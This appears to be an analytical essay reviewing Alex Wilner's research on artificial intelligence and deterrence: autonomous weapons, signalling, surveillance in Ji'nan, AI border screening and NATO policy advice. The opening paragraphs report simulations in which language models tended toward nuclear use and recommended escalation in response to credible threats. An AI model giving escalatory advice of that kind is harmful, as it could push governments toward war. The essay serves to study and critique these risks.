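The result on credibility is a problem for deterrence theory, which generally holds that believable threats work better, but it is poor evidence about human leaders. A president in a real crisis may fear for family, office and country, and can wait, consult allies or refuse to believe the information provided. No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, despite several severe crises, so the models' tendency to use them already differs from the human record. The models were also trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, and may reproduce its arguments because the setting resembles that material.

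Human wargames share part of this weakness, because the players know that nobody will die. Both kinds of simulation are better at showing what could happen than at estimating how likely it is. Language models have the practical advantage that researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change one detail, such as a deadline. That would be a sensible way to test a model before a government used it for advice, because the government would need to know how the model itself behaves.

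### Letting machines decide to kill

Writers on autonomous weapons usually distinguish three arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, the machine may find a target but cannot fire until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine fires unless a person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, it selects and attacks targets without giving anyone a chance to intervene.

At machine speed, these arrangements can differ less in practice than in name. Suppose 30 drones will reach a ship in two minutes, and an officer supervising its guns needs 20 seconds to check each target. The officer can check only six, so the guns engage the other 24 without any real human judgment, although the officer is formally on the loop. Approval in advance can involve just as little judgment if people accept whatever the software recommends. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a very reliable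 but imperfect automated aid performed worse on a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, similarly warns that a machine's prediction can become hard to distinguish from a person's judgment.

In his ninth point, Wilner suggests that states willing to let machines decide to kill may gain an advantage over those that insist on human control. Such an advantage is most plausible in defence against fast attacks, where waiting for human approval means being hit. Delegation might also make retaliation more certain, since it removes human hesitation. The Soviet Union pursued a related idea with Perimeter, a system to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected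 a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders, so it still relied on people.

An automatic threat, however, is only as reliable as its sensors. A rival that fears a malfunction cannot be sure that restraint will keep it safe, which weakens the reassurance that deterrence needs. Most leaders also want to keep control over escalation. The advantage Wilner describes is therefore likely to be real in a fight between drones and missiles, but much more doubtful in a decision to start or widen a war.

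Wilner's contrast only partly matches the divide between democracies and autocracies. Horowitz argues that autocrats have a reason to delegate to machines, because they often distrust their own soldiers and machines do not disobey or join coups. But autocrats also like to keep decisions in their own hands, which is a reason not to delegate. Declared policy on nuclear weapons does not follow the divide, since China has joined the United States, Britain and France in stating that it will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. Russia is not on Horowitz's list of states that have said this, and its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits the contrast better.

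These statements barely cover conventional weapons, where Wilner's point matters more in practice. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target, so American policy never fully matched the idea of a human in the loop. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, which Horowitz treats as a start towards shared norms. Outsiders cannot easily check any such commitment, because a drone under close human control may look the same as one that chooses its own targets. In 2026 the contrast between states fits some of their stated positions on nuclear weapons fairly well, but it is much less useful for predicting what their forces would do in combat.

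### Whether deterrence theory still applies

In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, James Johnson argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer hold once AI and autonomous systems are involved. Wilner takes the less radical view that AI is the next case for existing theory. In later work, he and his colleagues still set out to learn how AI intersects with "traditional deterrence theory and practice".

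Wilner has the better case wherever people decide what the machines may do. If a government programs its drones to fire on any ship that crosses a line, threatening the drones in the moment is useless. But a rival can still deter the government from giving that order, or persuade it to change the order later, if the rival makes its threat before the crisis begins. The people who write the rules still make the same estimates of success, retaliation and restraint.

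Johnson's challenge is stronger where leaders rely on a machine to interpret threats. The theory is based on the assumption that the challenger connects its actions with their consequences, but it does not cover how a language model will respond to a warning. If the pattern in *AI Arms and Influence* carried over to systems that advise governments, those systems could respond to a clear and credible threat by recommending escalation. Theorists could keep the concepts of denial, punishment and credibility, but they would need new evidence about which threats work.

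## Signalling, credibility and policy advice in the paper and in later work

A threat deters only if the adversary hears it and believes it. Wilner includes communication and resolve among his prerequisites for deterrence, but only two of his nine points have much to do with them. He suggests in the third that better logistics and planning could make military threats more persuasive, and in the eighth that surveillance could deter people if the state announces it. Most of his ideas about signalling, and all of his policy advice, come from texts he co-wrote in 2020 and 2021.

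### Logistics that an adversary can see

In their 2020 chapter, Wilner and Babb think "back-office AI" could make large international operations more feasible and therefore more persuasive as threats. Suppose an aggressor doubts a state's promise to defend a distant ally because it thinks the troops would need two months to arrive, by which time the war would be over. If AI-assisted planning cuts the delay to three weeks, the promise becomes more believable.

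The idea deserved more space than Wilner gave it, because a state can show the results of good logistics without showing the software. It can move a brigade across a continent in an exercise and let its rivals see how long that takes. But the exercise demonstrates only capability, so an aggressor that doubts whether the state would go to war for its ally will still doubt it afterwards.

### The jaywalkers of Ji'nan

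Wilner's example of announced surveillance is the Chinese city of Ji'nan. Cameras there photograph jaywalkers, and software matches their faces to identity photographs. The authorities can then display offenders' personal details on roadside screens and fine them automatically. Jaywalking reportedly fell by 90 per cent.

That figure came from the police, and Wilner took it from an article on the publishing site Medium. Wilner and Babb repeat it without naming the police, which makes it look like an established result. They do not explain how anyone counted the jaywalkers, at which crossings or over what period. The police had an interest in reporting that their system worked, and some pedestrians may have crossed where there were no cameras. Even if the figure is right, it cannot be used to separate the effect of face recognition from that of the fines and the public shaming.

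The jaywalking example also fits the conclusion badly. Wilner and Babb suggest that announced surveillance of cities and borders might convince criminals, terrorists and spies that their plans are unlikely to succeed, which is deterrence by denial. The cameras in Ji'nan deter by punishment, since they make a fine and some embarrassment more likely but do not stop anyone from crossing the road. A small penalty is enough to outweigh the minute or so a jaywalker gains, but a spy expects to gain far more, knows how to avoid cameras, and may have left the country before anyone identifies him.

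### Hyper-coercion and invisible capabilities

Darrell West and John Allen had used "hyperwar" for war in which software sifts data almost as fast as it arrives. In their 2020 chapter, Wilner and Babb add "hyper-coercion", the ability to foresee and forestall an adversary's next move. They suggest that it could produce a form of general deterrence, which discourages attack over long periods, as opposed to immediate deterrence, which stops a particular attack during a crisis.

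Wilner and Babb also describe five ways in which the same technology might make deterrence fail. One is a "flash war", an accidental conflict between automated systems reacting to each other, much as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Another, the chapter's most useful addition to the 2019 paper, is a failure of signalling. A government can count a rival's ships or estimate its economic output, but it has no comparable way to judge the quality of its software. It may therefore underestimate the rival and launch an attack that better information would have deterred. The rival would want to correct the mistake but could not realistically share its algorithm to prove its strength.

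Wilner and Babb credit participants at a May 2019 meeting in Ottawa with helping them see the problem. The meeting took place four months after the London symposium, which may explain why Wilner said so little about the problem in London.

The signalling problem also weakens the case for hyper-coercion, because rivals see little evidence that a correct prediction was made. If a navy keeps reaching a disputed island first, its rival might attribute this to a spy as readily as to predictive software.

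### Allies with different rules

Deterrence is also harder for an alliance because the allies may disagree about what AI is allowed to do. Wilner and Babb worry that members with little military AI, or with strict rules about using it, will operate more slowly and weaken the whole coalition's credibility. Governments with ethical objections might also refuse to share training data, or to act on intelligence that an ally's AI produced.

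Suppose two allies guard neighbouring stretches of coast. One lets its guns fire automatically at incoming drones, while the other requires an officer to approve every shot. An attacker that knows this will choose the second stretch. Wilner and Babb suggest that some states might conceal their ethical standards to avoid being exploited. But a democracy that hides its rules from adversaries also hides them from its own voters and makes it harder for allies to plan together.

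The interviews for the project's 2021 article give some idea of how far governments differ. Wilner and colleagues describe Germany as especially drawn to regulation and oversight because of its history of authoritarian rule. In Israel, which is not a NATO member, one interviewee reported "little resistance" to new technologies in national security. The interviews don't show that such differences have yet weakened a deterrent threat.

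### What cheap fighting shows about resolve

Wilner and Babb argue that AI could make some threats more credible because a government can send machines on missions that would be suicidal for soldiers.

In a note, they report the opposite argument from the political scientist Erik Gartzke. If automation reduces the losses from fighting, a technologically advanced state has less chance to show resolve, because it appears to risk less that it values.

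An example with invented numbers shows that both arguments can be right. Suppose a challenger threatens an island without knowing whether its protector is committed and values the island at 100, or is half-hearted and values it at 20. Saving the island would cost the protector 50 with soldiers or 5 with drones. A half-hearted protector would send drones but not soldiers, because 50 is more than 20. A threat to use drones is therefore believable from either kind of protector, as Wilner and Babb expect. But because either kind would send drones, the challenger cannot learn from their arrival which kind it faces. The arrival of soldiers would have shown that the protector was committed, and Gartzke thinks automation removes this advantage.

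The difference matters when drones might not be enough to stop a challenger. A challenger that expects to shoot them down wants to know what the protector would do next, and deploying cheap machines doesn't show that. AI is therefore more likely to strengthen threats of limited retaliation than promises to fight a long war with heavy losses. RAND researchers similarly concluded from their wargame that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

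### The border study

Wilner's project gathered some evidence of its own on European border security. Between January and March 2020, the researchers interviewed experts at institutions including Frontex, the EU's border agency; GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency; the Alan Turing Institute; and the security company Darktrace.

One of the technologies they considered was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded system that its developers tested at border crossings in Greece, Hungary and Latvia in 2019. A computer-generated figure on a screen questions travellers while software scans their faces for "micro-expressions", brief movements that supposedly reveal stress or deceit. The system then gives border guards a first assessment of each traveller's risk.

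Wilner and Babb describe this method without questioning whether it works. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) examines the system more critically, as part of a wider business in "emotional AI" and a long history of attempts to detect lies. If serious lies are rare, most of the travellers the software flags will also be honest. Suppose 100 travellers in every 100,000 are lying about something serious, and the software judges 80 per cent of liars and 80 per cent of honest people correctly. It will flag 80 liars and 19,980 honest travellers, so only about one flagged traveller in 250 will be lying. Guards would soon learn to ignore most of the warnings. The system might still deter smugglers for a while if they believed it worked.

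Wilner and Babb drew five early lessons from the study. Deterrence comes from the whole process around the technology, including what guards and other agencies do with a warning. A defender must balance showing its capabilities against protecting them. Adversaries may adapt or move elsewhere. Ethics will strongly influence how states use and justify the technology. The fifth lesson is that measuring success requires a "complicated counterfactual", meaning an estimate of what people would have done without the technology.

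The difficulty of measuring deterrence affects every claim about it in Wilner's work. Border seizures are as ambiguous as interception rates in Ukraine. If a border post installs AI and its drug seizures fall from 50 a year to 30, smugglers may have given up, but they may also have moved to another crossing or learned to fool the system.

Expert interviews cannot settle which explanation is right, because they record what informed people believe rather than what smuggling gangs decided. A better test would be to install the system at randomly chosen crossings and publicise it at only half of them. Guards at every crossing, including those without the system, would search a random sample of vehicles to estimate how much contraband was getting through. A larger fall in smuggling at the publicised crossings would be evidence of deterrence, provided the traffic had not moved to the other crossings.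 Smugglers talk to one another, so even this experiment would probably be imperfect.

In 2021 Wilner and colleagues turned four of the five lessons into the "four things to consider" of their article's title. They left out the fifth, on the counterfactual, but kept a version of it in the text, writing that governments that hide their use of AI will find it almost impossible to know whether AI deterred anyone.

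### Revealing enough, but not too much

The 2021 article also contains the project's clearest account of the signalling dilemma. Joe Burton, a security researcher in New Zealand, told Wilner and colleagues that nuclear deterrence worked because people knew what a nuclear explosion looked like. An AI capability that nobody can demonstrate will deter much less. Darek Saunders of Frontex pointed out that agencies do not publish how they detect things, so a smuggler who is caught cannot tell whether AI, good intelligence or bad luck was responsible.

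Publishing more would create its own problem, which Richard Pinch, formerly of GCHQ, described as "educating the adversary" about what to watch for. The article gives an example from the Mediterranean, where European authorities used AI to intercept more people smugglers but soon found that smugglers were sending out misleading mobile-phone data to confuse the tracking. Wilner and colleagues see such adaptation as a partial success for denial, because it makes smuggling more expensive, but also as a process that produces more sophisticated smugglers.

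Anthony Finkelstein, then the British government's chief scientific adviser for national security, proposed, as a compromise, letting adversaries know that the technology exists while keeping its technical details secret. This is sensible, but knowing that it exists may not be enough to deter them. A smuggler who hears that a border has "AI" learns very little about the chance of being caught. Evidence of performance, such as a published interception rate, would change the smuggler's estimate, and a government can sometimes release that without explaining its methods.

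Wilner and colleagues therefore call for research into an AI equivalent of openly testing a nuclear or anti-satellite weapon. The AI Security Institute's 2026 hacking tests had some features of such a demonstration, although the institute did not design them as a threat. It published success rates and costs for attacks on a purpose-built network, so the results were impressive without exposing anyone's real defences. However, the tests showed only what two American companies' models could do, not whether the British government would use such models against an enemy.

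Faked demonstrations could make such tests less convincing. *Synthetic Deterrence* (2026), a conference paper, introduces its title phrase for coercion in which AI-generated simulations replace real demonstrations. The earlier island example suggests a limit to this. If a weak state can produce a convincing film of a weapons test as easily as a strong one can, a rival cannot tell from the film which of them it is facing. Rivals would then want to see tests in person or through their own sensors, and a state with a real capability might find it harder to prove.

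### Military AI against the conditions for deterrence

More recently, Lonergan tested these ideas by comparing the properties of military AI with the conditions for successful deterrence, including clear communication, credibility and reassurance. She finds that the same property often helps meet one condition but undermines another. Autonomy can make a threat more credible if the defender can signal it. But it weakens reassurance if the challenger fears that nobody can call the machines off, even when the defender knows it can do so. Very fast punishment has a similar drawback, since it may arrive before the challenger has had time to back down.

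AI systems are opaque both because companies and governments keep their models and data secret and because even the engineers who build a model often cannot explain a particular output. A defender may therefore be unable to explain its own system fully, even if it wants to. This problem goes further than Wilner and Babb's concern about secrecy, because a government could misjudge its own capability and sincerely make a threat that it cannot carry out.

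Lonergan is more hopeful about prediction. Better inferences about an adversary's intentions should reduce the misunderstandings that cause deterrence to fail, if the data and algorithms are reliable. She also reports Edward Geist's argument that AI may be a "fog of war machine", more useful for deceiving an enemy than for seeing through its deceptions. If so, states could keep hiding their nuclear forces, and deterrence would hold because they could still retaliate, though secrecy would make other capabilities harder to signal.

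Her comparison is more systematic than Wilner's nine points, but it is still an analysis of concepts. She presents her conclusions as plausible propositions for others to test.

### Advice to governments

Wilner makes no recommendations in the 2019 NATO paper. He and his co-authors offer advice only in the later texts, mostly about what researchers should do next.

| Advice | For whom | Source |
|---|---|---|
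| Study AI and deterrence across disciplines, including criminology, psychology and computer science | Researchers | Wilner and Babb |
| Test the theory with case studies and, where possible, statistics | Researchers | Wilner and Babb |
| Give private AI firms and experts reasons to work with governments | United States, Canada and Europe | Wilner and Babb |
| Develop an AI equivalent of an open weapons test | Researchers and governments | Wilner and colleagues |
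| Signal capability and intent without helping adversaries adapt, and within allies' ethical requirements | United States | Wilner and colleagues |

The advice on private firms rests partly on an interview in Washington in January 2019. The interviewee estimated that fewer than ten thousand people would determine the next generation of AI, and wondered what would happen if they refused to do military work. Wilner and Babb feared that China, where companies have less freedom to refuse, would benefit. The advice on signalling is the most relevant to deterrence, but it describes the problem more than it solves it, and Wilner and colleagues call it "no small feat".

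Kunertova (2026) gives more specific advice in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. She wrote the study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, and drew on interviews, an expert workshop and future scenarios. Her seven recommendations include training commanders to understand AI, rehearsing backup systems and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a response. In the last, "Deter by ambiguity", she advises NATO to show that it can withstand attacks on its AI while hiding how sensitive systems work. She also advises it to warn that interference could have serious consequences, without disclosing exactly what would provoke them.

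This seems to contradict Wilner and Babb, who fear that a challenger that cannot judge a defender's AI will have less reason to hold back. They differ from Kunertova partly because they want to deter different things. Wilner and Babb mainly want to use AI to deter other kinds of attack, which requires the challenger to know that the AI is good. Kunertova wants to deter attacks on the AI itself, and a saboteur who cannot tell how a system works will find it harder to know whether corrupting some of the data would achieve anything.

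Her approach still depends on some openness, since NATO cannot demonstrate resilience in complete secrecy. She acknowledges that it also requires NATO to distinguish sabotage from an ordinary malfunction. Otherwise, the alliance would not know when to carry out its threat or against whom.

Kunertova also recommends that allies delegate command authority in advance for situations that leave little time to decide. This would reduce the delays that Wilner and Babb expected in an alliance whose members follow different rules, but national governments would have to give up some control at the most dangerous moments. Her workshop offers one reason to think allies could agree on responses. Faced with an imaginary AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region, participants generally preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare as first responses and rejected the use of a nuclear weapon's electromagnetic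 pulse over NATO territory. They cared more about targets, damage and casualties than about whether the attacker had used AI. But like the experts Wilner interviewed, they were not in danger when they gave their views.

No NATO member appears to have published a strategy specifically on AI and deterrence. Canada paid for Wilner's project, so its defence policy offers the closest thing to a natural test of whether the research influenced policy. *Militarizing AI*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, dates the country's first defence AI strategy to 2024. The Department of National Defence's *DND/CAF AI Strategy* (2024) is a general plan for adopting the technology, with sections on managing change, ethics and safety, training and partnerships. In March 2026, Kunertova still listed a deterrence strategy for AI decision-support systems among the things NATO needed to do.

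### Reception and Wilner's later work

The London symposium's official evaluators thought that many of AI's effects on deterrence might cancel out, but they were particularly worried about machine speed. They did not include AI in their recommendations for further research.

Later authors have cited the paper mainly as an example of writing on the subject. Hunter and Bowen listed it in a note with two other NATO papers. Wilner and Babb named it as one of three recent exceptions to the neglect of AI in deterrence research, along with RAND's wargame report and an article by Horowitz. Neither citation uses any of the nine points as evidence. Lonergan describes a fifth wave of deterrence research, as Wilner and colleagues did in 2021, but she does not name Wilner. The overlap is poor evidence of influence, because by 2025 many scholars were writing about new technologies and deterrence.

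Wilner has continued to work on the subject. Wilner (2022), a survey of deterrence after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, has a section on emerging technologies. His Carleton University profile lists a 2024 chapter on delegitimization in the "information environment", a 2024 article with Marshall Palmer on deterring foreign interference in elections, and a 2025 foresight paper with Ryan Atkinson on AI and national defence. In 2025 he received another grant from Canada's defence department to study AI and deterrence. His current projects examine deepfakes as tools of coercion, the subject of his fifth point in 2019, and the influence of AI on deterrence in present-day conflicts.
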